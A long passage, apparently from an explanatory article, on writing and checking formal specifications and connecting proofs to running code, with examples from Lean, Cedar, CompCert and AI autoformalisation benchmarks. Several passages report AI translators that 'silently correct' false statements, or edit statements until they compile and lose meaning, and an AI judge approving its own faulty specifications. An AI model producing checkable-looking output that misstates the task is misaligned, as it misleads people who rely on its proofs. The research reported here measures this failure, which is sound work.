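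A *missing input condition* has the opposite effect. The merge sort theorem also assumes that `le` is transitive, meaning that if `a` may come before `b` and `b` before `c`, `a` may come before `c`. Without this condition the theorem is false. For example, if the elements are rock, paper and scissors, and each may come before whatever beats it, every arrangement has at least one pair in the wrong order, so no program can sort them. The proof attempt fails, perhaps after much work, and the author learns that a condition is missing.

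The author may then repair the theorem in a way that weakens it. Assuming that the input contains no duplicates, which some inputs satisfy, might make a difficult proof succeed, but the theorem would then also hold for a function that deletes duplicates. Callers must also ensure that their input meets every condition in the theorem, or they lose the guarantee.

A formal definition can also *differ from ordinary usage*. Subtraction is the best-known case. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a bank wants to be sure that a withdrawal never overdraws an account:

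```
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat := balance - amount

theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem that the new balance is never negative is true, but only because every natural number is at least zero. A customer with 100 in the account can withdraw 500 and have a balance of 0. A better specification requires the new balance plus the amount withdrawn to equal the old balance. This is false when the customer withdraws 500 from 100, so the proof fails until the author adds the condition that the amount is no larger than the balance.

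The remaining defect is *needless detail*, which fixes the algorithm when only the result matters. The Lean file on merge sort proves that the first half of a list of n elements has (n + 1)/2 of them, rounded down. This fact helps in proofs about merge sort, and the library marks it as internal. If it were in the specification of sorting, a correct insertion sort would fail, and the developers could not change the algorithm without changing the specification. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a test that has to change when you reorganise the code internally does not express a requirement, and the same criterion works for specifications. Whether a detail is needless depends on the user, since stability is essential for the table of names but not needed for the median age.

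### Properties, a simple program or one guarantee

The sorting specifications above are all lists of properties. An author can instead write a short program that obviously gives the right answer, and require the real program to agree with it. For sorting, the short program could be this one:

```
def put (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: put x ys

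def simpleSort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => put x (simpleSort xs)
```

`put` inserts a number into a sorted list, in front of the first number that is at least as large. `simpleSort` sorts the rest of the list and then uses `put` to insert the first number. It is slow on long lists, but a specification doesn't need to be fast. A faster function, `fastSort`, must satisfy `∀ xs, fastSort xs = simpleSort xs`.

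De Moura recommends this method, arguing that "a naive program is a specification". For example, he wrote six lines defining a tree and a function that applies an operation to every value in it. He then asked an AI for a version whose recursion would not run out of memory on deep trees, with a proof that it computes the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines of code and proof without supervision, and the reader needs to study only the original six.

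Any programmer can review a reference program, and people who cannot read it can still run it on cases they know. It also gives an answer for every input, so it cannot leave a case unspecified by accident. However, it also specifies details that the user may not need. A version of `simpleSort` for records would be stable, because `put` places each record before others with the same key. An unstable `fastSort` would then fail to meet the specification, even if the user only wanted a median. A mistake in the reference program also becomes a requirement on the real one.

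Listing properties leaves the programmer more freedom than giving a reference program. Each property can be read separately and usually has a plain-English version that someone who knows the application can judge, though only someone who reads the formal language can check that the two versions agree. The weakness is that a reviewer can see whether each listed property is right but has to think of any missing ones unaided. To reduce this risk, an author can use both methods and prove that the reference program has the properties, as the course notes do for insertion sort.

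The most modest specification is a single narrow guarantee, such as that a program never crashes. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, gives the example of Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that rules out memory errors in safe Rust code. The same specification serves every program, so specialists can review it once and programmers don't need to write a new one. It applies even to software whose full purpose nobody could formalise. But, as in the earlier Prusti example, it doesn't guarantee that the program gives the right answers.

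### Cedar

Amazon's Cedar uses both properties and a reference program. It is an open-source language for access-control policies, the rules about who may do what in an application. For each sensitive operation, the application sends a request to Cedar's engine, which replies "allow" or "deny". In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) give the example of a to-do-list application, where one policy permits users to do anything with a list they own and another forbids interns to create lists. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) explains that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, a system that confines AI agents, partly because a program can always decide how two Cedar policies compare.

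The engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and no policy forbids it. The team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, and there the rule is almost as short as in English. Simplified, it is:

```
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then allow else deny
```

Here `forbids` and `permits` are the lists of policies that apply to the request. The team proved seven properties of the model:

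- If any policy forbids a request, the engine denies it.
- If no policy permits a request, the engine denies it.
- If the engine allows a request, some policy permitted it.
- Neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them affect the decision.
- To save time, the engine can consider only the policies that its selection algorithm picks out for a request, and the decision will be the same.
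- If the validator, a tool that checks policies in advance, accepts a policy, then evaluating it never causes a type error, such as testing whether one user is less than another.
- Every function in the model finishes.

A security officer who doesn't know Lean could judge the first three. The second and third are logically equivalent, since each is the other read backwards.

The seven properties also don't require the engine to allow a request that some policy permits and none forbids. An engine that denied every request, together with a validator that rejected every policy, would therefore satisfy all seven. This is the access-control version of the function that returns the empty list. Cedar's specification does cover this case, because it includes the model itself and the line of code above, but someone who reviewed only the seven properties would not know that.

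Disselkoen and colleagues give the size of each part in lines of code:

| Part | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The production code is about nine times as long as the model, or seven times without the parser, which has no model. Much of the difference comes from optimisations and helpful error messages. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that building the model and proving its properties took about six months. Lean's *Test "cedar"*, a page that compares independent checkers, lists the exported Cedar development at 15.9 million lines, including unused parts of the library. The fastest checkers accept it in about ten seconds.

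Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. In one, the validator, as defined in the model, could run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that each recursive function finishes, and the team found the bug while writing that proof. Random tests had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are rare.

Testing found 21 other bugs. The team found ten of them by running the Lean model and the Rust code on the same random inputs and comparing the results. The other 11 came from testing properties of the Rust code directly, for instance that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. The proofs covered a short model, while the tests covered a much longer program, including the parser, which had no proofs, so these totals don't show that testing is five times as useful.

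Some of the faults were in the model, which wrongly rejected `::` in internet addresses, for example, while the Rust code correctly accepted it. The most instructive disagreement was about the length of a string, which can be measured in bytes, code points (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) or graphemes (what a reader sees as single characters). The letter é, stored as an e followed by a combining accent, is three bytes, two code points and one grapheme. The model and the Rust code counted differently, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it would confuse users more than it helped them. The developers had a similar problem later, when they added dates and times. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that they first had to resolve ambiguities in the written proposal.

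Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. For example, the parser crashed on some malformed policies, which the tests could not have found because they generated only well-formed ones. By April 2026, according to de Moura, Amazon was running about 100 million comparisons between the model and the Rust code every night, and released a version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests were up to date.

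Even if the engine is correct, a customer can write policies that permit the wrong things, and the engine will enforce them. Torlak describes tools that help customers check their policies by proving, for example, that a set of policies denies every request or that two sets allow exactly the same requests. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers.

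### Should a specification be short?

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the main argument for keeping specifications short, which is that reviewers read them in place of the proof. The shorter a specification is, the more likely someone will read it properly. Cedar's developers put simplicity and readability first when they wrote their model, but they also wanted it to cover as much of the language as possible, and each feature it covers makes it longer.

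Brevity can hide omissions, though. The shortest specification of sorting in this section is also the worst. "The queue returns items in the order in which they arrived" is also short, and it sounds complete. But Tolmach and Klaus list some of the questions that an engineer would have to answer before proving anything about a queue that several processes use at once, such as whether the computer can run out of memory, whether code that the queue calls can use the queue again before the first operation has finished, and which operations happen in a single indivisible step. Each answer makes the specification longer, but without all of them it is incomplete.

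For some software, a full specification may be no shorter than the code. A post on the programming blog Haskell for all quotes a specification for a service that runs coding agents. The specification's start-up section is a page of pseudocode that initialises each variable and calls each function in turn. The post objects to marketing such a document as a substitute for code. *The Specification Spectrum* also claims, without giving measurements, that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

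Galois goes further and claims that most software has no precise and coherent specification to write down. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels are exceptions, because they have clear boundaries and their designers and users broadly agree on what they should do. The company spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, which has a well-maintained standard. But PDF readers also try to open faulty files, and each repairs them differently, so most files in a large collection can't be classed as good or bad. The resulting specification described neither what real readers do nor what everyone agrees they should do. When Galois asks clients for a specification of their systems, some produce two slides and others a 7,000-page document.

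Cedar is a useful counterexample, but Amazon designed the language to be easy to analyse, so it is a favourable case. The length of a specification probably depends on how many separate rules or decisions determine the program's behaviour. If the behaviour follows from a few rules, as in sorting or access control, the specification can state those rules and leave out most of the code. If it comes from thousands of separate decisions, a complete specification has to include each one and will be about as long as the program.

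One reply is to prove only some of a system's properties. Galois observes that most systems follow some formal specification in their core functions, even if nobody could say exactly what they should do elsewhere. A bank could prove that transfers never create or destroy money, and have testers check the layout of statements. This seems the most practical answer for ordinary software, provided users learn which parts the proof covers.

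Another approach is to write the specification in layers. Cedar has seven sentences for people who want to know how decisions work, a model of 1,673 lines for engineers who need the details, and the Rust code below that. A proof connects the first two layers, so a reader of the sentences can rely on them without reading the model. Proving that the production code matches a specification is harder. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains that this requires a specification at a lower level of abstraction, which takes much more work to write. Cedar's developers chose to test that connection instead.

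Reusable definitions also make specifications shorter. `List.Perm` replaces a paragraph about how often each number occurs, and anyone who has learned it once can read it everywhere. Torlak wrote five of the policy-analysis tools in 39 lines of Lean and proved them correct in another 512, within one working day. This was possible because the tools share 2,239 lines of model and 21,747 lines of proof. The property each tool checks can be stated in a sentence, such as "these two sets of policies allow the same requests", because Cedar's model already defines what it means to allow a request.

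But a reader who skips the definitions can miss an important condition. Torlak's theorems apply only to "well-formed" data, which must include an entry for every user, file or other object mentioned in the policies, the request or the data itself. Without this condition, nearly all the interesting properties fail. If a policy written to forbid a request looks up an attribute of an object with no entry, it causes an error, and Cedar ignores policies that cause errors. Cedar may then allow the request, even if someone has proved that the policies deny it for all well-formed data.

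## Testing whether the specification is right

Careful readers still miss mistakes in specifications. The course notes on sorting, for example, misdescribe one of their own clauses. Authors can also test a specification, as they would a program. Five checks are worth making, and they are given here roughly in order of effort. None can prove that a specification matches the requirement, because the requirement is in ordinary language or in somebody's head, but each can show that a specification is wrong.

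### Find an example that satisfies the assumptions

A theorem covers only the cases in which all its assumptions hold, so an author should first make sure that there are some. Kimina's translation of "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", which made x a natural number, shows what can happen otherwise. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, report the example. With a proof added, the translation amounts to this:

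```
theorem step (x : Nat) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  cases x with
  | zero => simp at h
  | succ n => rw [Nat.pow_succ] at h; omega
```

The proof has two cases. If x is 0, then 3ˣ is 1, which is not 5. If x is n + 1, then 3ˣ is three times 3ⁿ, and 5 is not a multiple of 3. Either way the assumption `h` is false, and anything follows from a false assumption. No step of the proof uses the value of 3ˣ⁺², so the same commands would also prove that it equals 45, or that 1 = 0.

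To check whether the assumption `3 ^ x = 5` can hold, the author can try to prove `∃ x : Nat, 3 ^ x = 5`, which means "there is a natural number x such that 3 ^ x = 5". The attempt fails because no such number exists. A tool can also test for contradictory assumptions by keeping them and replacing the theorem's conclusion with `False`. If the new theorem has a proof, the original is vacuous.

If x is a real number, 3ˣ = 5 has a solution, log 5 / log 3, or about 1.46. Then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45, so the claim that it is 51 is false, as it should be. When Cornish and colleagues gave Kimina the correct sentence, with 45 in place of 51, it did make x a real number.

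An author can show that a theorem about a program isn't vacuous by finding one input that meets all its conditions, but the theorem may still cover very little. For example, the empty list meets the conditions of a sorting theorem that assumes the list has at most one element. An ordinary input, such as an unsorted list with duplicates, is a better choice because it would expose that restriction.

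Testing odd examples also helps, because the assumptions may allow cases the author never meant to include. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI translation of the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library defines their inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity. The translation is false because it omits the condition that every matrix in the set is invertible.

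### Run it on known inputs and outputs

An author who knows the correct outputs for some inputs can check that the specification accepts them and rejects wrong ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used this test on specifications that AI agents wrote for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The agents wrote them in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Verus specifications are logical formulas that cannot normally be run, so the researchers extended a tool that compiles them into ordinary Rust code.

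Each specification has a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs. Either can accept too much or too little. The researchers illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, and returns −1 if the number is absent:

| Test | Right verdict | A faulty specification that the test exposes |
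|---|---|---|
| input list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | accept | requires each number to be larger than the one before |
| input list [3, 2, 3] | reject | checks the length of the list but not its order |
| search for 24 in the first list, output −1 | accept | allows only positions in the list |
| search for 20 in the first list, output 3 | reject | allows any position that holds 20 |

Ordinary test suites consist mostly of valid inputs with correct outputs. They contain few cases that a specification should reject, so they can miss specifications that accept too much. Of the specifications GPT-5.3-Codex wrote, 76.6% accepted everything they should, but only 57.8% also rejected everything they should. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its specifications passing every test, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their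 specifications did not compile.

These models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may well do better. Still, a model could often write the program but not its specification. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one correct output. The same model solved 153 of them in Python.

A specification can pass all these tests and still be wrong about an input that nobody tried. The benchmark has about 230 tests per problem on average, far more than most authors would write by hand. Testing also requires knowing the right answers, which is easy for a contest problem with an official solution and harder for a new product.

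### Plant faults in the program

The author can also introduce a fault into a correct program and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification allows the fault. Suppose the specification of `larger` required only that the result equal one of the inputs. Changing `a > b` to `a < b` would make the function return the smaller number, but the proof would still succeed, showing that the specification is missing a clause. This test can also reveal impossible assumptions, because every faulty program passes when the specification contains one.

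A surviving fault doesn't always mean that the specification is weak. If the author changes `a > b` to `a ≥ b`, the proof rightly succeeds, because the two versions give the same results. Somebody has to decide whether each surviving change matters. In the insertion sort above, changing ≤ to < makes no difference for numbers, but it makes the sort unstable for records. A proof may also fail only because its tactics relied on the old code, so the author needs a counterexample to be sure that the specification rejects a fault. One such counterexample is the inputs 3 and 5, for which the altered `larger` returns 3.

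Authors tend to plant the kinds of fault they already have in mind. Real mistakes, such as those in programs submitted to Codeforces, are less predictable. Contestants there can "hack" a program that has passed the official tests by submitting an input that breaks it. Agarwal and colleagues ran the broken programs on these inputs and used the wrong outputs as tests that a specification must reject. Some faulty specifications passed all the official tests and failed only these.

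One can test an AI translator in a similar way, by planting faults in the informal text. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so if the translation can be proved, the translator has changed the meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that experts had marked as free of errors, and used an AI to alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and an automatic prover then tried to prove or refute each translation.

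All four specialised translators corrected many false steps. Goedel, which handled correct steps best of the four, was also the most likely to correct false ones. The researchers suggest that training models to produce provable Lean statements teaches them to repair errors. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, corrected false steps much less often, but they are also far larger, so the difference may not be due to training alone.

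The method gives a minimum rate of unfaithful translation, because the prover sometimes fails to settle a statement. It also misses changes of meaning that don't affect whether a statement is true. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator would get a perfect score by turning every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1.

### Prove consequences that ought to hold

An author can test a specification by trying to prove the consequences they expect it to have. Any function that meets `Sorts` should return a list with the same length and sum as its input, and sorting the result again should change nothing. All three properties follow from the two clauses of `Sorts`. With the weaker specification that requires only the same members, the proof about length fails, and the author learns that this specification allows the function to drop duplicates.

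An author can check a specification by proving that it has the consequences they expect. A contradictory specification passes this check, since everything follows from a contradiction, so it is best to look first for an example that satisfies the specification. The author also has to think of the right consequences. For a lock that protects shared data, one obvious consequence is that at most one process holds it at a time. A lock that nobody can acquire satisfies this, so the author should also prove that a waiting process can eventually get it.

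*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to AI-written models of eleven real systems, ranging from a simple lock in an operating system to ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. The models are in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once, and a program called a model checker explores the states that each model can reach. The benchmark tests in four stages whether a model is grammatical, runs, matches recordings of the real system, and has properties that the system ought to have. In the original tests, the models violated 8.3% of the properties that rule out something bad, but 41.9% of those that require something good to happen eventually.

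The team later tested newer language models and described the results in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*. The leading ones scored almost perfectly on grammar, but averaged about 46% on agreement with the real system and 41% on expected properties. They often reproduced a textbook version of the algorithm instead of describing the code they were given. In ZooKeeper, for instance, servers vote for a leader, and a server's new vote replaces its old one. The TLA+ model that Claude Sonnet wrote kept both, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded.

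The AI's model also combined two steps into one. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later round of voting, it first moves to that round and then processes the message. The model refused such messages, so it could never reach a state that the real system enters in every election. Both mistakes are syntactically valid and look reasonable, but comparing the model with recordings of the real system exposes them.

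These averages come from models used without specialised tools. The same team's agent for this task, Specula, gets full marks on both measures, so the low scores do not show a limit on what AI can do. Even full marks cover only the recorded behaviour. In one run, the recordings did not include one of a lock's operations, so the benchmark could not test that part of the model.

### Compare two versions written separately

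The check that takes the most work is to have two people or systems write the specification without seeing each other's work, and then prove that the two versions are equivalent. For sorting, the proof would show that both accept the same outputs for every input. If one writer assumed that the sort must be stable and the other did not, the proof would fail. A list sorted by age in which Ann and Cem are both 30 would be a counterexample, since only one version lets them change places. The writers could then ask the client which behaviour is right.

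Comparing two mathematical theorems takes more care, because any two true statements are trivially equivalent, since each can be proved without using the other. When Zhang and colleagues compared AI-written theorem statements, they required each proof to use the statement it started from. They proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 in which the two statements were written differently. The search ended without a proof for the other 70 pairs, which may or may not be equivalent.

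Two authors can also misread the requirement in the same way. This is a particular risk with AI, and the versions in that comparison all came from one agent with different tools switched on. Using different models helps, but they may share mistakes learned from similar training data. Sometimes the requirement itself is ambiguous. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) presents a set of cases in which the text supports several readings, and a formal statement that is faithful to one is unfaithful to another. Only the person who set the requirement can say which reading is intended.

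### How often AI-written statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues used AI to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, and measured how many translations compiled and how many were faithful. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. Their own agent, which used GPT-5.2 and could read Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%). The judges accepted 131 of them (57.7% of all 227 statements). Three people reviewed the 67 that the judges rejected, and the majority found 54 wrong and 13 faithful.

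Lean's error messages account for much of this gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled but failed the judges' test from 9 to 76. An AI that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it may remove part of its meaning.

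Newer models appear to be much better. With one attempt and no tools, about 95% of the statements that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced compiled, and GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of each model's total. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found only 4 to be wrong. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. The true error rate is still unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

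It isn't surprising that most rejections become false alarms as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge misses 10% of wrong translations and flags 10% of correct ones, then 79% of the translations it flags are actually wrong when 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. A judge that was useful for checking a weak translator may therefore mostly waste people's time with false alarms when the translator improves.

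AI judges also miss errors. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that had compiled but failed a concrete test. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) compared methods on 1,810 pairs of informal and formal statements, and its own mechanical checks accepted wrong translations least often. An AI judge is best used to find suspicious statements, with a test or proof to settle each case where possible.

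### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A formal *statement* can differ from the written one, and so can a formal *proof*, with different consequences. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) mainly documents the mismatch between proofs. Its main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalisation.

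The first, simpler case is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but ChatGPT was given a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof shows that the claim is true, but it isn't evidence for the original argument.

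They found two differences of this kind in the Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds the result of an operation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version uses five, so the Lean lemma is weaker. The second difference is that the paper and the Lean code use different methods to prove different bounds on a term involving pressure.

This is good evidence that the Lean code doesn't certify every line of OpenAI's paper, but it isn't evidence against the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. A weaker lemma is harmless if it is strong enough for the rest of the formal proof, and the kernel has confirmed that it is. The final statement still has to be faithful, and that needs a separate check.

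A user of software relies on the statement that was proved. If an AI proves that a program meets its specification by a different argument from the one in the design document, the program still meets the specification, but the user loses the guarantee if the AI proves a different specification. A change in an intermediate lemma matters only to someone who relies on that lemma directly, for example to verify another component. The written argument matters more to engineers who have to modify the program, and to mathematicians, who often want to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem is true.

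Bastounis and colleagues also describe a case in which the statements were wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 checked declarations. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised. Meta had used other AI systems to check the statements' meaning, but when Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them, he could not find one without a fatal error.

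### What the theorem on ambiguity rules out

In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation in nine other unknowns has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if such an n exists. The theorem shows that no program can decide whether such an n exists for every equation of this kind, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. More complicated definitions make the question harder without limit.

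From this they conclude, informally, that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". The precise result is that no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. A translator that may ask the author or decline to answer can still be right whenever it does answer. The theorem doesn't estimate how often such cases arise in practice. Similarly, Cedar's developers proved that every function in their model terminates, even though no program can decide this for arbitrary programs.

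The result also depends on requiring the translator to refuse when r does not exist. The translator could instead write "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for the resulting r". This sentence is false if there is no such n, but it is a reasonable translation of the textbook's claim, and the translator can write it without deciding whether n exists. It would also meet the standard of Cornish and colleagues, who expect a false claim to stay false.

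The practical danger is that Lean's library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, although an empty set has no smallest member. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity for a number that the textbook failed to define. Software requirements often contain the same gap. "Give the patient the first free appointment" doesn't cover the case where there is none, and if the specification uses a function like Lean's, the software may give a patient appointment 0 when the clinic is full. The first check catches this, because the author has to prove that a free appointment exists or specify what happens when none does.

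## Connecting the proof to the program that runs

A specification can be right and its proof valid while the installed program does something else, because the theorem is about a model of the program. Take a Rust function that pays money into an account:

```
fn deposit(balance: &mut u32, amount: u32) {
    *balance += amount;
}
```

The type `u32` holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and `&mut` lets the function change the caller's balance. Someone could model the function in Lean and prove that a deposit never lowers the balance:

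```
def deposit (balance amount : Nat) : Nat := balance + amount

theorem never_lower (balance amount : Nat) :
    deposit balance amount ≥ balance :=
  Nat.le_add_right balance amount
```

The model's numbers again have no upper limit, so the model omits the case where the sum doesn't fit into 32 bits. In that case, the program stops with an error under Rust's default development settings. Under the default release settings, the sum wraps around, and a deposit of 1 into an account holding 4,294,967,295 leaves a balance of 0. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI that reads a program and writes a model of it can omit an error path in the same way, and the proof will still succeed.

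Compilers can also remove code that the author of a model relies on. The C standard doesn't define what happens when signed arithmetic overflows, so a compiler may assume it never does. If `b` is positive and a programmer writes `if (a + b < a)` to catch an overflow, an optimising compiler can delete the check. When the program runs, the operating system may not give it the memory it requests, or a faulty device may overwrite its data.

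### Generating the code or translating it

For a new program, the simplest remedy is to write only the model and generate the code from it. SampCert, a library for differential privacy, does this. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out one person's data from them. Lean's slides from June 2026 describe an attack that broke this guarantee by exploiting floating-point arithmetic, the computer's approximation of real numbers. SampCert draws its noise from discrete distributions, and its developers proved the samplers correct in more than 12,000 lines of Lean. Amazon uses the samplers in a commercial service. A custom extractor generates the code, so users have to trust the extractor and whatever compiles or runs its output, instead of Lean's compiler.

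Most programs already exist, and for these the translation has to go the other way. Aeneas translates Rust source code into Lean. For `deposit` it produces roughly this:

```
def deposit (balance amount : U32) : Result U32 :=
  balance + amount
```

The Lean function returns the new balance instead of changing the old one. This is a fair translation because Rust prevents any other code from reading or changing the balance while `deposit` has access to it. A `Result` is either a value or a failure, and adding two `U32` values fails if the sum is too large. The theorem that a deposit always succeeds and never lowers the balance is now false, so the author has to add the condition that the sum fits in a `U32`. Under that condition, the development and release versions behave alike.

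Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and using Aeneas to verify it. According to the Lean slides, the engineers don't have to keep to a special subset of the language. Users of such a proof still have to trust the translator and the Rust compiler. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a mechanical translator's mistakes are at least systematic, so correcting one rule corrects every program that uses it, whereas an AI's mistakes have to be corrected one at a time.

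Aeneas is made for safe Rust. Programmers can mark code as `unsafe` to do things that the compiler cannot check, and according to the slides, such code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Google's tool Anneal lets developers describe an unsafe operation with an axiom, which then becomes part of the trusted base. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes another workaround, in which engineers model unsupported fragments by hand and add assertions that the compiler checks, to tie each model to the original code.

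### A verified compiler

Translating the source still requires trusting the compiler. CompCert's developers removed most of the need for that trust by proving once that their compiler is correct for every program it accepts. A toy compiler for sums such as 2 + (3 + 4) illustrates the method. Its target machine has a stack of numbers and two instructions. Push puts a number on the stack, and add replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The compiler turns a number into a push instruction, and a sum into the code for its left side, then the code for its right side, then an add instruction.

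The theorem is that running the compiled code puts the value of the expression on top of the stack and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged. For a single number, this is obvious. For a sum, assume the theorem holds for both sides. The code for the left side pushes its value, the code for the right side does the same, and the add instruction replaces the two values with their sum. By induction, the theorem holds for expressions of any size.

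CompCert compiles C, a language with loops, pointers and function calls, and optimises the code in many passes, each with its own proof. Its theorem is roughly that if compilation succeeds and the source program has defined behaviour, the assembly code behaves in a way that the source program allows. The user still has to trust the formal definitions of C and the assembly language, as well as the assembler, the linker and any part of the compiler that the proof doesn't cover.

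Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and print a checksum of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and settings and compared the output. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

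Csmith also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but they were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. It found none in the verified optimisation passes, although other compilers had many bugs in theirs. About six years of processor time spent testing the early 2011 development version found no wrong-code bugs.

CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also had a fault. The model set no limit on a number that had to fit in a 16-bit field, so the compiler sometimes generated an instruction with a number that was too large. The proof was valid for the model but not for a real processor. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

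### Proofs about the machine code

A proof about the binary file itself does not depend on the compiler. Goel, Hunt and colleagues produced such proofs in 2014, in *Simulation and Formal Verification of x86 Machine-Code Programs that make System Calls*, using a model of the x86 processor that included requests to the operating system. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a Lean proof that covers a Linux process from start to exit. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began the project in mid-September 2026 and published the proof six weeks later.

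Leip argues that a model of machine code is smaller than a model of a source language and works for any compiler, and even for handwritten assembly, but it makes the proof longer. Before a C program's own code runs, glibc, the usual C library on Linux, runs start-up code that calls `strcmp`, a function that compares text. The glibc version that the proof had to cover has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The version in musl, a simpler library, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps when compiled for RISC-V. Anthropic and the company Theorem chose this processor family for the proofs in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

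The x86 proof rests on several assumptions:

- The processor matches the one in the developers' virtual machine.
- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the process interferes with it.
- The user has not changed glibc's tuning options.

The assumption about the processor matters because glibc picks its version of `strcmp` to suit the processor. On a different machine, the same file may run instructions that the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also allows the process to crash or get stuck during start-up, and guarantees how it ends only if it reaches the program's main function.

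The approach also works for larger programs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the machine code of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, which is still a lot for anyone to read.

### Comparing the model with the program

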